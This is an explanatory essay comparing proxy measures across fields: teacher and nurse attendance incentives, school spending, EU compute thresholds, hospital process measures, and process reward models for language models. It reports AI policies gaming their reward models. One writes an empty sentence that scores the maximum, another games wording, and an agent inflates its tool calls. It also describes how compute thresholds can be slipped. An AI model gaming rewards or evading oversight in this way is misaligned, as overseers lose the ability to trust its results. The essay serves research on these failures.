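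Seva Mandir monitored attendance in both schemes, but it decided on exceptions only in the schools, where it employed the teachers, judged the photographs and paid the salaries. If a camera broke, the teacher had to call within 48 hours, and Seva Mandir sent someone to replace it. Teachers complained that a day of four hours and 55 minutes earned them nothing. This strictness was unfair to some of them, but it also left no friendly supervisor able to excuse an absence. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research network involved in both experiments, concludes that supervisors with any discretion over the incentives will quickly undermine them.

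Nobody randomly assigned control over exceptions, and the two schemes differed in other ways. The nurses faced fines and suspension, while the teachers could earn more than before, and the government had less freedom in managing nurses than Seva Mandir had with its own staff. Still, the nurses' attendance fell as exemptions rose, even though the stamping machines and official penalties stayed in place. This makes control over exceptions a more likely explanation than a weakness in attendance as a measure.

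Even perfect enforcement might have done little for patients. While more nurses were coming to work, the number of patients at an open centre did not clearly rise, and it stayed below one at any given time. Villagers may not have noticed the improvement, may have given up on public care or may not have wanted the services offered. In the schools, by contrast, children attended about as often in both groups when a school was open, so each extra day a school opened meant more teaching.

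### Money for schools

Money comes earlier in the causal chain than attendance, because a school must first turn it into staff, working hours and buildings. The camera schools spent about as much on salaries as the comparison schools and got more teaching for it. Their spending came with a condition, however, so this result doesn't show how much extra money achieves without one.

Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in the United States, using events such as court rulings and changes in funding formulas that gave some schools more money than others. *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?* (Jackson and Mackevicius, 2024) is a meta-analysis of these studies. On average, an extra $1,000 per pupil a year for four years raised test scores by 0.0316 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil up by just over one percentile. It also raised the share of pupils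 who went to college by 2.8 percentage points.

The effects vary widely around these averages. Jackson and Mackevicius estimate that 90 per cent of such policies would change test scores by between −0.004 and 0.067 standard deviations, and college-going by between 0.5 and 5.1 percentage points. Extra spending almost always helps, but the same sum can raise college-going ten times as much in one place as in another.

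Handel and Hanushek (2024), in *Contexts of Convenience*, found similar averages but drew a more cautious conclusion. In their analysis, a 10 per cent rise in spending increased test scores by 0.065 standard deviations and attainment, such as graduation or college entry, by 5.5 per cent. They attribute about half of the variation between test-score studies, and over three-quarters of the variation between attainment studies, to real differences in what the money achieved. How schools used the money appears to be crucial, but whether it was earmarked or resulted from a court order did not explain which increases worked best.

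The two teams disagree about whether past results can predict the effect of the next spending increase. Jackson and Mackevicius use the spread of past effects to forecast new ones and judge publication bias minimal. Handel and Hanushek object that the studies come from whichever places happened to allow a clean comparison, so nobody can say what population of policies they represent. They also suspect publication bias and flaws in the studies push the estimates upwards. Both teams accept that money usually helps, but the objection affects how far a legislature can rely on the estimated size of the effect.

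In *A state-level perspective on school spending and educational outcomes*, Reber and Goodman (2025) compared American states and found that the relationship between spending and test scores was about half as strong as the average causal effect in Jackson and Mackevicius's work. For graduation it was a quarter as strong or less, and after adjusting for poverty or income the relationship was generally close to zero. Reber and Goodman warn that these are not causal estimates, because states also differ in their pupils' needs and in what schools must pay for staff. Mark Weber, a school-finance specialist at Rutgers University, argues in NEPC's *Recent Brookings Report Misrepresents Research Consensus on School Funding* (2025) that the method is too simple to estimate the true effect. A weak correlation can hide a real effect if needier states have to spend more to reach the same results, but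 a ranking of states by spending would still be a poor guide to how well their pupils are doing.

### Computing power as a regulatory threshold

AI regulators also use an input as a proxy, but a high value brings duties instead of money, so developers have a reason to keep it low. The input is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would need a week to perform 10²⁵ operations.

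The European Union's AI Act uses this figure, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm to society). The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties began to apply in August 2025. An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

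Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds partly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and calculate it before releasing the model. Measuring it costs little, and companies that rent out the chips can help verify the total without revealing trade secrets. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold also spares small developers.

The causal chain from compute to risk is longer. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors on its training task, a pattern called a scaling law. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goals. Each step loses some fidelity, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but they argue that it is hard to game. With a given training method, a developer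 who uses less compute gets a weaker model, so the obvious way to stay under the threshold also lowers the risk.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes the approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her description of the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk.

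Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the thresholds' purpose. They want compute to be a first filter that identifies models for regulators to examine and makes companies study the risks. Later tests of what a model can do should determine which safeguards it needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise treats compute as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer attention.

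This reply answers part of the objection. If the filter catches a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing, and the regulator can correct the mistake. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, the later tests may never happen. The defence therefore depends on how many dangerous models a developer can build with less compute than the threshold, and that number can change without any change in the law.

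### When the same compute buys more

Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, four times the European threshold, would take 0.5 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below it. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress rather than deliberate evasion, but the regulator would miss the model in either case.

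Meanwhile, the largest developers keep using more compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, 81 of which will also have passed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can thus miss models as capable as those it once caught, while covering more models than regulators can examine. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed models but give regulators even more to examine, so an automatic yearly adjustment in either direction would not solve both problems.

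Developers can also reach a capability without doing all the counted computation themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how they can get comparable capabilities with much less compute through *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the answers of a stronger one. They can also fine-tune an existing model, training it further for a particular purpose, typically using less than 1 per cent of the compute that went into the original. Both methods weaken the argument that a model built with less compute is less dangerous.

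Counting more of the compute would not necessarily help. A recital in the AI Act's preamble suggests including the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They note that later improvements can raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually uses only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run. Adding that 1 per cent would barely change the total, so the regulator would still not see the jump in capability.

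The shift of computing from training to use is even harder for thresholds to accommodate. A developer can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) states that current thresholds leave this computing out. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold could use it to become as powerful as one above, and reproduces a chart in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. An older model of about GPT-4's level, though, might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount.

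Regulators could count this computing toward the threshold, but the total would depend on how people use a model as well as on how its developer trained it. The same model might fall below the threshold when it answers a quick question and above it when it works on a problem for a week. Nobody could calculate the total before release, although early warning was one of the main reasons for measuring an input.

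## Rewarding correct procedure in health care

Paying for procedure rewards what a midwife does for a patient, which is one link further along the causal chain than having her on the payroll. Health care relies on it heavily because clinical trials can show which steps save lives. A process indicator is normally the percentage of patients who should receive a step and do, such as heart-attack patients who get aspirin on arrival or patients with a broken hip who have surgery within 24 hours.

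These indicators have practical advantages over outcome measures such as death rates. Doctors have much more control over whether a heart attack patient gets aspirin than over whether the patient survives, and the result is available the same day. Because aspirin suits both mild and severe heart attacks, hospitals' scores need little adjustment for how sick their patients are. Staff can also tell from a low score which step to fix, whereas they would have to investigate a high death rate to find its cause.

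### How many patients it takes to find a difference

Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, worked out how much data it takes to tell a better hospital from a worse one. They took four kinds of drug that trials had shown to save lives after a heart attack: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. From the trial results, they estimated that the best possible use of all four would cut the death rate from 30 to 14 per cent. They imagined two hospitals with identical patients, each with 450 heart-attack admissions a year. Thirty per cent of patients die at Hospital A, which uses none of the drugs, and fewer die at Hospital B, which uses them some of the time.

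| Death rate at hospital B | Data needed when comparing deaths | Data needed when comparing treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year | Under 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |
| 25% | 3 years (1,350 patients per hospital) | About 3 weeks (27 patients per hospital) |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

Most of the gap arises because the hospitals differ more in treatment than in deaths. In the middle row, hospital B achieves 31 per cent of the possible use of the treatments, so the hospitals differ by 31 points in treatment but only 5 in deaths. The number of patients needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detecting the difference in deaths would take about (31/5)², or 38, times as many patients.

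Several of the assumptions make death rates look like a better measure of care than they are. The starting death rate of 30 per cent was the highest in a set of Scottish hospital data. In the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, only 11 per cent of untreated patients died, and at that level full treatment would save about 5 patients in 100 instead of 16. On the other hand, Mant and Hicks counted only care with a proven effect on survival. They acknowledge that death rates become more useful if hospitals also differ in other ways, such as the skill of their cardiac arrest teams.

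Lilford, Chilton and colleagues (2010) made a more general comparison in *Evaluating policy and service interventions*, considering a study that tests whether staff have improved at a step they used to follow half the time. Measuring the bad outcome takes about four times as many patients as measuring the step, even when the outcome occurs only after a mistake. When mistakes account for a quarter of the risk, it takes more than 200 times as many. But a smaller sample isn't always cheaper, because hospitals often record deaths routinely, while finding out what staff did usually requires someone to read case notes or watch them work.

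### The case against judging hospitals by deaths

In *Use and misuse of process and outcome data in managing performance*, Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues (2004) argued that outside bodies should not use league tables of outcomes to judge hospitals. They accepted that outcomes might be a reasonable measure in some high-risk surgery, the field of surgeon report cards, but thought outcomes had little validity as a measure in acute medicine. A bad ranking stigmatises a whole institution, and its managers may try to improve the figures instead of the care.

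The usual remedy is to adjust death rates for how ill the patients were. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, call this the "risk adjustment fallacy". Adjustment cannot allow for differences that nobody recorded, and it can make a comparison less fair. Suppose that being over 75 adds 5 deaths per 100 patients in a rich district and 15 in a poor one. A model that applies the average of 10 everywhere will make the poor district's hospital look responsible for 5 extra deaths per 100 patients over 75. Lilford and colleagues argue that, even after adjustment, over half of the hospitals with the worst care are likely to have death rates in the normal range.

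Process measures also have this problem, because sicker patients need more steps and give staff more chances to make mistakes. Lilford and colleagues suggest counting errors per opportunity instead of per patient, which removes at least part of the bias. They also expect process scores to prompt more hospitals to act. In 20 randomly chosen British maternity units, they found no correlation between how well a unit followed one evidence-based standard and how well it followed others, so even a unit with good results probably had something to improve. They calculate that patients would gain more if every hospital improved by 10 per cent than if managers perfectly identified the worst tenth and improved only those (10 per cent against 7.2).

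They object to basing rewards and punishments on outcomes. They would still use death rates as a warning sign, and would investigate a hospital whose rate was at least three standard deviations from the expected figure.

### How weakly process scores track survival

Measured care and death rates are weakly correlated, so each is a poor guide to the other. Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, compared process scores at 962 American hospitals with the risk-adjusted share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days. The scores covered drugs at admission and discharge, advice on giving up smoking, and the time staff took to restore blood flow to the heart. Together they explained 6.0 per cent of the variation in death rates between hospitals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. In the idealised chain with correlations of 0.8 between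 neighbouring links, process explained 41 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, studied 3,657 hospitals and ten performance measures published by Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. They compared death rates at hospitals at the 25th and 75th percentiles of performance. In heart-attack care, the higher-scoring hospitals had 0.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients within 30 days and 1.2 fewer within a year. For heart failure and pneumonia, the differences ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per 100 patients.

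*The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (Commonwealth Fund, 2007) reports that Jha and colleagues found 7 to 15 per cent lower odds of death among patients at high-scoring hospitals. This result is similar to the previous one, though it sounds more favourable. For a condition that kills 15 patients in 100, it means about one to two fewer deaths per 100 patients.

One reason for the weak relationship is that the measures cover very few of the steps in a patient's care. Medicare's set had five for heart attack, three for pneumonia and two for heart failure. Lilford, Chilton and colleagues cite an estimate that a patient in intensive care goes through 178 clinical processes a day. According to California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*, Michael Rapp, who directed quality measurement at the agency that runs Medicare, responded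 that a study of all 22 of its measures would probably have found larger differences.

Hospitals also tend to score near the maximum on simple steps such as giving aspirin, so the remaining differences in treatment have little effect on survival. By Mant and Hicks's generous estimate, full treatment saves 16 more patients in 100 than no treatment. If one hospital gave 90 per cent of the recommended treatment and another gave 98 per cent, they would then differ by about 1.3 deaths per 100 patients, or by 0.4 if only 11 per cent of untreated patients die.

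Records can also differ from what patients receive. One of Medicare's measures counts aspirin prescriptions at discharge, whether or not patients take the pills. A nurse can tick the box for smoking advice after either handing over a leaflet or talking with the patient for twenty minutes.

Luck is also part of the reason the link between care scores and death rates is weak, since even a perfect record of care could not predict luck. But even if luck caused four-fifths of the variation in death rates between hospitals, the scores in Bradley and colleagues' study would explain less than a third of the rest.

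The small differences that do exist may not come from the measured steps. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, report that for most heart-attack measures, the differences in deaths were three times as large as the clinical studies behind the measures would predict. They attribute this to high-scoring hospitals also doing other things well, though these hospitals' patients may also have been healthier in ways that the adjustment missed. If a hospital improves only its aspirin score, its patients may therefore gain only about a third of what a comparison between hospitals suggests. This is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal Goodhart.

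Results from Medicare's public reporting fit this explanation. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, a systematic review, summarises a 2010 before-and-after study by Werner and colleagues. Process scores rose by 3.3 percentage points for heart attack, 7.6 for heart failure and 8.8 for pneumonia. The death rate for heart attack fell by 0.6 percentage points. Death rates for the other two conditions did not clearly change, although their process scores had risen more. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of reporting from those of other changes in the same years.

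### Exception reporting in the United Kingdom

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in the United Kingdom in 2004, pays general practices for looking after patients with chronic diseases. Each practice keeps a register of patients with each disease and earns money according to the percentage of them who meet each indicator. Some indicators require a check, some a treatment, and some an intermediate result such as blood pressure below a target.

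Under *exception reporting*, practices may leave unsuitable patients out of the calculation. According to *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England*, the grounds include terminal illness, failure to attend after three invitations, and blood pressure that stays high on the largest dose the patient can tolerate. Without exceptions, doctors would lose income because of things they cannot control and might press treatment on people who should not have it.

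Exceptions also raise a practice's score without any change in care. A practice that treats 80 of the 100 patients on a register scores 80 per cent. If it excepts ten of the untreated patients, it scores 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent. If the threshold for full payment is 90 per cent, a practice with ten exceptions has to treat only 81 of its 100 patients. *Mind the gap* (2008) recommends that practices earn full payment only if they treat every patient they have not excepted as unsuitable.

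Doran and colleagues analysed the scheme's first year (quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Pay for Performance Programs in the United Kingdom*, 2009). The median practice excepted 6 per cent of patients. The exception rate was the strongest predictor of achievement, and a 1 per cent increase in exceptions went with a 0.31 per cent increase in reported achievement. A few practices appeared to have reached high scores by excluding large numbers of patients. The 0.31 figure does not measure gaming, because honest exceptions also raise a practice's score. They mostly remove patients who went untreated because treatment was unsuitable for them.

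By 2008–09 the median exception rate was 4.5 per cent, but it varied widely by type of indicator. It was 2.7 per cent for indicators that required only a measurement, 5.7 per cent for those that required patients to reach an intermediate result, and 10 per cent for those that required a treatment. The rate for beta blockers in heart disease was 24 per cent. A doctor can take almost anyone's blood pressure but often has good medical reasons to withhold a drug, and an outsider may struggle to tell a good reason from an excuse. Process measures are therefore open to case selection when those being assessed decide which patients count.

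It is less clear how many practices abuse this freedom. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008) reported that a later study by Doran and colleagues found gaming through exceptions to be rare. But *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* notes that outside inspections are not comprehensive and that nobody knows how effective they are.

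*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, reports that several of them noted gaming. Practices were slightly more likely to exclude patients who were older or poorer or had several illnesses, and excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. The published percentages therefore leave out some of the patients at greatest risk, though the deaths alone are not evidence of gaming, since practices may properly exclude the terminally ill.

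*Do the UK government's new Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) scores adequately measure primary care performance?* also found no sign that the early scores led to measurable changes in the population's health. But the test was early, and drugs that prevent heart disease can take years to show their effect.

### A deadline for antibiotics

Medicare's pneumonia measures included prompt antibiotics. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, set a standard that emergency patients diagnosed with pneumonia should receive antibiotics within six hours of arrival (Watts and Bryan, 2012, *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria*). Some assessments used four hours instead. The standard was meant to prevent dangerous delays, but earlier studies had found that crowding and unusual symptoms could hold up treatment. A doctor who cannot yet tell whether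 a patient has pneumonia can protect the hospital's score by giving antibiotics at once, so critics linked the rule to overdiagnosis.

Suppose 60 patients arrive with a cough and fever. Forty clearly have pneumonia and get antibiotics in time. The other 20 need tests that will finish after the deadline for giving antibiotics, and half of these patients will turn out to have pneumonia. If the doctors wait for the results, they treat 40 of 50 pneumonia patients on time and score 80 per cent. If they treat all 20 doubtful patients immediately, the score rises to 100 per cent, but ten people receive antibiotics they do not need. Those ten do not lower the score, whether they keep the wrong diagnosis or are removed from the count once doctors correct it.

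*Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, a study of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals, found that 12.0 per cent had an inappropriate diagnosis. Inappropriately diagnosed patients who received a full course of antibiotics had more side effects from the drugs than those who did not. The study did not test the effect of a deadline, and doctors would make some of these mistakes without one, so the 12 per cent figure does not measure how much overdiagnosis the rule caused.

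Deadlines are still used elsewhere. For one type of severe heart attack, *Institutional variability in processes of care and outcomes* (2025) describes a target of 90 minutes from first medical contact to a procedure that reopens the artery, or 120 minutes if the patient has to change hospitals. An electrocardiogram can usually identify this type of heart attack within minutes, so doctors have less reason to treat patients before diagnosing them.

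### What a process measure needs in order to work

A process measure needs proof that the step it tracks improves the outcome. Trials provided that proof for aspirin after a heart attack. One of Medicare's two measures for heart failure was whether staff had assessed how well the heart was working. That assessment helps a patient only if it changes the treatment, so scores could easily rise without changing the death rate.

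A trial also proves the link only for patients like those who took part. Antibiotics help people with bacterial pneumonia, but a deadline can lead staff to give them to people who have something else. An auditor who checked the timing would find nothing wrong, because staff did give the drugs on time. To detect the problem, a regulator would also have to count the patients who received antibiotics for pneumonia they did not have.

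The other requirement is a record that the assessed party does not write alone. British practices report both the care they gave and the patients they excepted, much as the nurses in Udaipur reported their own exempt days. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* avoided relying on reported exceptions by calculating results for everyone on the register. That works for research, but basing pay on it would penalise doctors for patients they were right not to treat. Having an outside reviewer check a sample of exceptions would be fairer.

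The reviewer could use a checklist or read the whole file as an expert. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl note that reviewers agree more often when they use a checklist, while an expert who reads the whole file can catch errors missing from the checklist. Both methods take clinical staff a lot of time, though electronic records should reduce it. But a box that a nurse ticks on a screen is still her own account of what she did. A pharmacy's dispensing log comes from someone else, so a reviewer can check her account against it.

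## Rewarding reasoning steps in language models

When a language model solves a problem in written steps, developers can reward each step or only the final answer. The steps help produce the answer as well as record the work, because the model generates each one from the text before it, so an error in the second line can carry through to the last. But the text may leave out part of what led to the answer, and a model rewarded for its steps can learn to write steps that only look good.

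Researchers have compared the two approaches mostly on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer against a key.

### Who labels what

If a shop sells pens at £3 each and takes £2 off any order of five or more, six pens cost £16. A model might write that six pens come to £20, the discount is £4 and the total is therefore £16. An outcome label marks this solution as correct, while a process label marks it as wrong from the first step.

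People cannot read every solution a model generates during training, so developers collect a limited number of labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether the final answer is right, and a *process reward model* predicts whether each step is right.

Labels for an outcome reward model take little human work to produce. When Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a program compared each final answer with the key, and every step of a solution got the same label as its answer. For their process reward model, people read the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake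 counted as correct and all the rest as incorrect. Uesato and colleagues had labels for 1,560 solutions after discarding about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous.

This expense has led researchers to automate the labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that check steps with formal logic software, and others that ask a person only when the automatic signals are uncertain. One influential method, *Math-Shepherd* (2023), derives its step labels from final answers. A model takes a solution up to a given step and completes it several times. If six of eight completions reach the right answer, the step can receive a score of 0.75. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses scores of this kind, whereas a human label is 0 or 1.

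This method scores each reasoning step by what the model outputs after it, without a person reading the step. A faulty step can therefore score well if the model usually recovers from it, and a sound step can score badly if the model usually fails to finish the work.

### Turning many scores into one

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to reduce each solution's step scores to a single number. The usual choices are the last score, the product of all the scores, and the lowest score. The right choice depends on what the scores mean. If each score estimates the chance that the solution will end up correct, the last one makes sense because it takes the most text into account. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes. Using the lowest score rates a solution by its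 weakest step.

The table applies all three rules to invented scores that judge each step separately.

| Solution | Last | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, scoring 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Twelve steps, each scoring 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| One sentence announcing that the model will solve the problem, scoring 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last score does not reflect the doubtful third step in the first solution. The product penalises the second solution for its length, although none of its steps looks doubtful. The third solution scores highest under every rule, because sentences without mathematical claims cannot contain mathematical errors.

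### Ranking answers and training on the scores

A developer can use a reward model to rank answers without changing the model that produces them. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem and weighted each solution by its estimated chance of being correct. They picked the final answer with the largest total weight, and then the highest-weighted solution that reached it.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the policy, which is the model that generates the solutions. In one version by Uesato and colleagues, the policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the process reward model picked the best, and the policy continued from there until it reached an answer. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions and repeated the cycle for up to five rounds.

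Ranking puts much less optimization pressure on the reward model than reinforcement learning does. A bad solution that scores well can win only if it is among the 96 being ranked. Reinforcement learning makes such solutions more common in the next round, so the policy can end up producing mostly solutions that exploit a weakness ranking rarely exposes.

### The safety argument for supervising steps

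Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research non-profit, made the safety case for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). If developers optimise a system only for its final results, it may score highly by exploiting flaws in how people measure those results, and the developers may not understand its method well enough to notice. If they instead build the system from steps they understand, and judge each step on its merits, the system gains nothing from a step whose only virtue is raising the final score. Stuhlmüller and Byun also pointed to tasks such as long-range forecasting, where results arrive too late to train on.

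Uesato and colleagues share the concern, and mention systems that might subtly manipulate people to raise a metric. (A related training method, MONA, has an overseer judge an AI system's actions without waiting for their consequences.)

Stuhlmüller and Byun's safety argument depends on a judge who can recognise a good step, and on keeping the final score out of that judgment. Labels like Math-Shepherd's fail the second condition because they rate a step by how often the completions that follow it succeed. If a manipulative step makes a high final score more likely, it will get a high label. Developers who derive step labels from results may therefore get more detailed feedback without the safety benefit.

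### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues tested the two forms of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They counted wrong final answers and had people look for mistakes in solutions whose final answers were right. The table gives both error rates as percentages. Policies "trained on final answers" learned from their own solutions that reached the right answer, and saw no human-written solutions beyond five examples in their prompt.

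| Training and choice of answer | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Trained on final answers, ranked by outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, ranked by outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |
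| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |

Without reward models, training on final answers did almost as well as imitation, giving wrong answers 23.5 per cent of the time against 22.3 per cent, but the reasoning was worse. Policies trained directly on final answers made mistakes in at least 12.4 per cent of the solutions that reached the correct answer, compared with 3.8 per cent for the policy trained on the process reward model. The size of this gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed about what was a mistake. The figures are 2.1 and 0.5 per cent if both raters had to see the mistake, and 22.8 and 7.1 per cent if one was enough.

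The last row complicates the case for step labels, because a reward model trained only on final-answer labels produced reasoning with no more mistakes than one trained on human step labels. Its predictions also agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. This is probably because the mistakes made so far are the best clue to whether a partial solution will reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

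Imitating human solutions also helped greatly to reduce wrong steps. A policy trained first to imitate them and then on final answers, with an outcome reward model ranking its solutions, had a 3.7 per cent rate of wrong steps. Human-written solutions contain information about process, even though nobody scores them.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder, competition-style problems. People judged every step, while a program checked the final answers for the comparison model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8 per cent. But Lightman and colleagues' experiment tested ranking, and it did not show how the process reward model would hold up if a policy were trained against it.

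### Why DeepSeek did without process reward models

In its January 2025 paper on training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It said that individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. It also said that a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

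For the mathematics problems, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the final answer. It also avoided learned *outcome* reward models when training R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, again because of reward hacking. The concern about hacking therefore applied to learned reward models, whether they scored reasoning steps or outcomes. The difficulties of defining and labelling steps, however, do come from measuring the process.

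### Policies trained on step scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested what happens when a policy optimises only a process reward model's scores. They trained a small policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. Their training method, GRPO, has the policy write several solutions to each problem and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They ran it with two publicly available process reward models, Skywork and Qwen.

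With Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write the same sentence every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This empty compliance received the maximum score because Qwen checks for the first wrong step, Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and the sentence contained no wrong step.

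The policy trained with Skywork wrote elaborate solutions that were mostly wrong. Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword these solutions without changing the mathematics, to find out what earned the reward. On a fresh set of problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed the scores a larger Skywork model gave them, so the drop was probably not a side effect of rewording. The remaining 57 per cent of the gain did not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since almost none of it led to correct answers.

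The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find and exploit flaws in these reward models without anyone planning an attack. It is weaker evidence about process supervision in general, because the problems were far too hard for such a small policy, leaving the reward models few good solutions to reward, and because the experiment had no matching policy trained on final answers. Such a policy might also have solved almost nothing, but it couldn't have earned a high reward while failing.

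### Fading out the process reward

Step scores can also supplement a reward for the final result. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) studied this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, using an agent that edits film trailers. The agent looks through footage, uses editing tools and submits a result, often after dozens of turns, each made up of one action and the response to it. The tasks were choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cuts, and Fine Cut, a longer task covering sound and transitions.

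The researchers gave each turn a training signal with two parts:

signal = result term + λ × process term

The result term compares the finished work with other attempts at the same task, and is the same for every turn. The process term compares an AI judge's score for each turn with its scores for the same turn in the other attempts. One policy was trained with λ at zero and another with λ fixed at 0.5. For a third, λ started at 0.5, fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, and stayed there until training ended at update 50.

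| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Result only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the score for the finished work fell. The judge gave higher scores for behaviour that normally helps an editor, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on mistakes, and the agent did more and more of it. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 under result-only training, and often reached its limit before submitting anything. Fading out the process reward more than made up for the drop in the score for the finished work.

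Almost all of the gain over result-only training came from Fine Cut. On the three shorter tasks, the faded version averaged 0.568 and result-only training 0.559. One possible reason is that the untrained agent's good and bad turns were more evenly mixed on Fine Cut than on the other tasks, with the process judge rating 17 per cent as good and 36 per cent as bad. A reward for the result alone gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so it can't separate useful turns from mistakes. Early in training, the process reward can help separate them. Later, the agent gains more by overdoing whatever the judge rates highly, and removing the process reward takes away that incentive.

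Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade out the reward after seeing the training curves from using a fixed weight, so other tasks may need a different schedule. A developer also needs a reliable score for the finished work, to see when the two measures diverge and to train on afterwards.

### Is it harder to learn from final answers?

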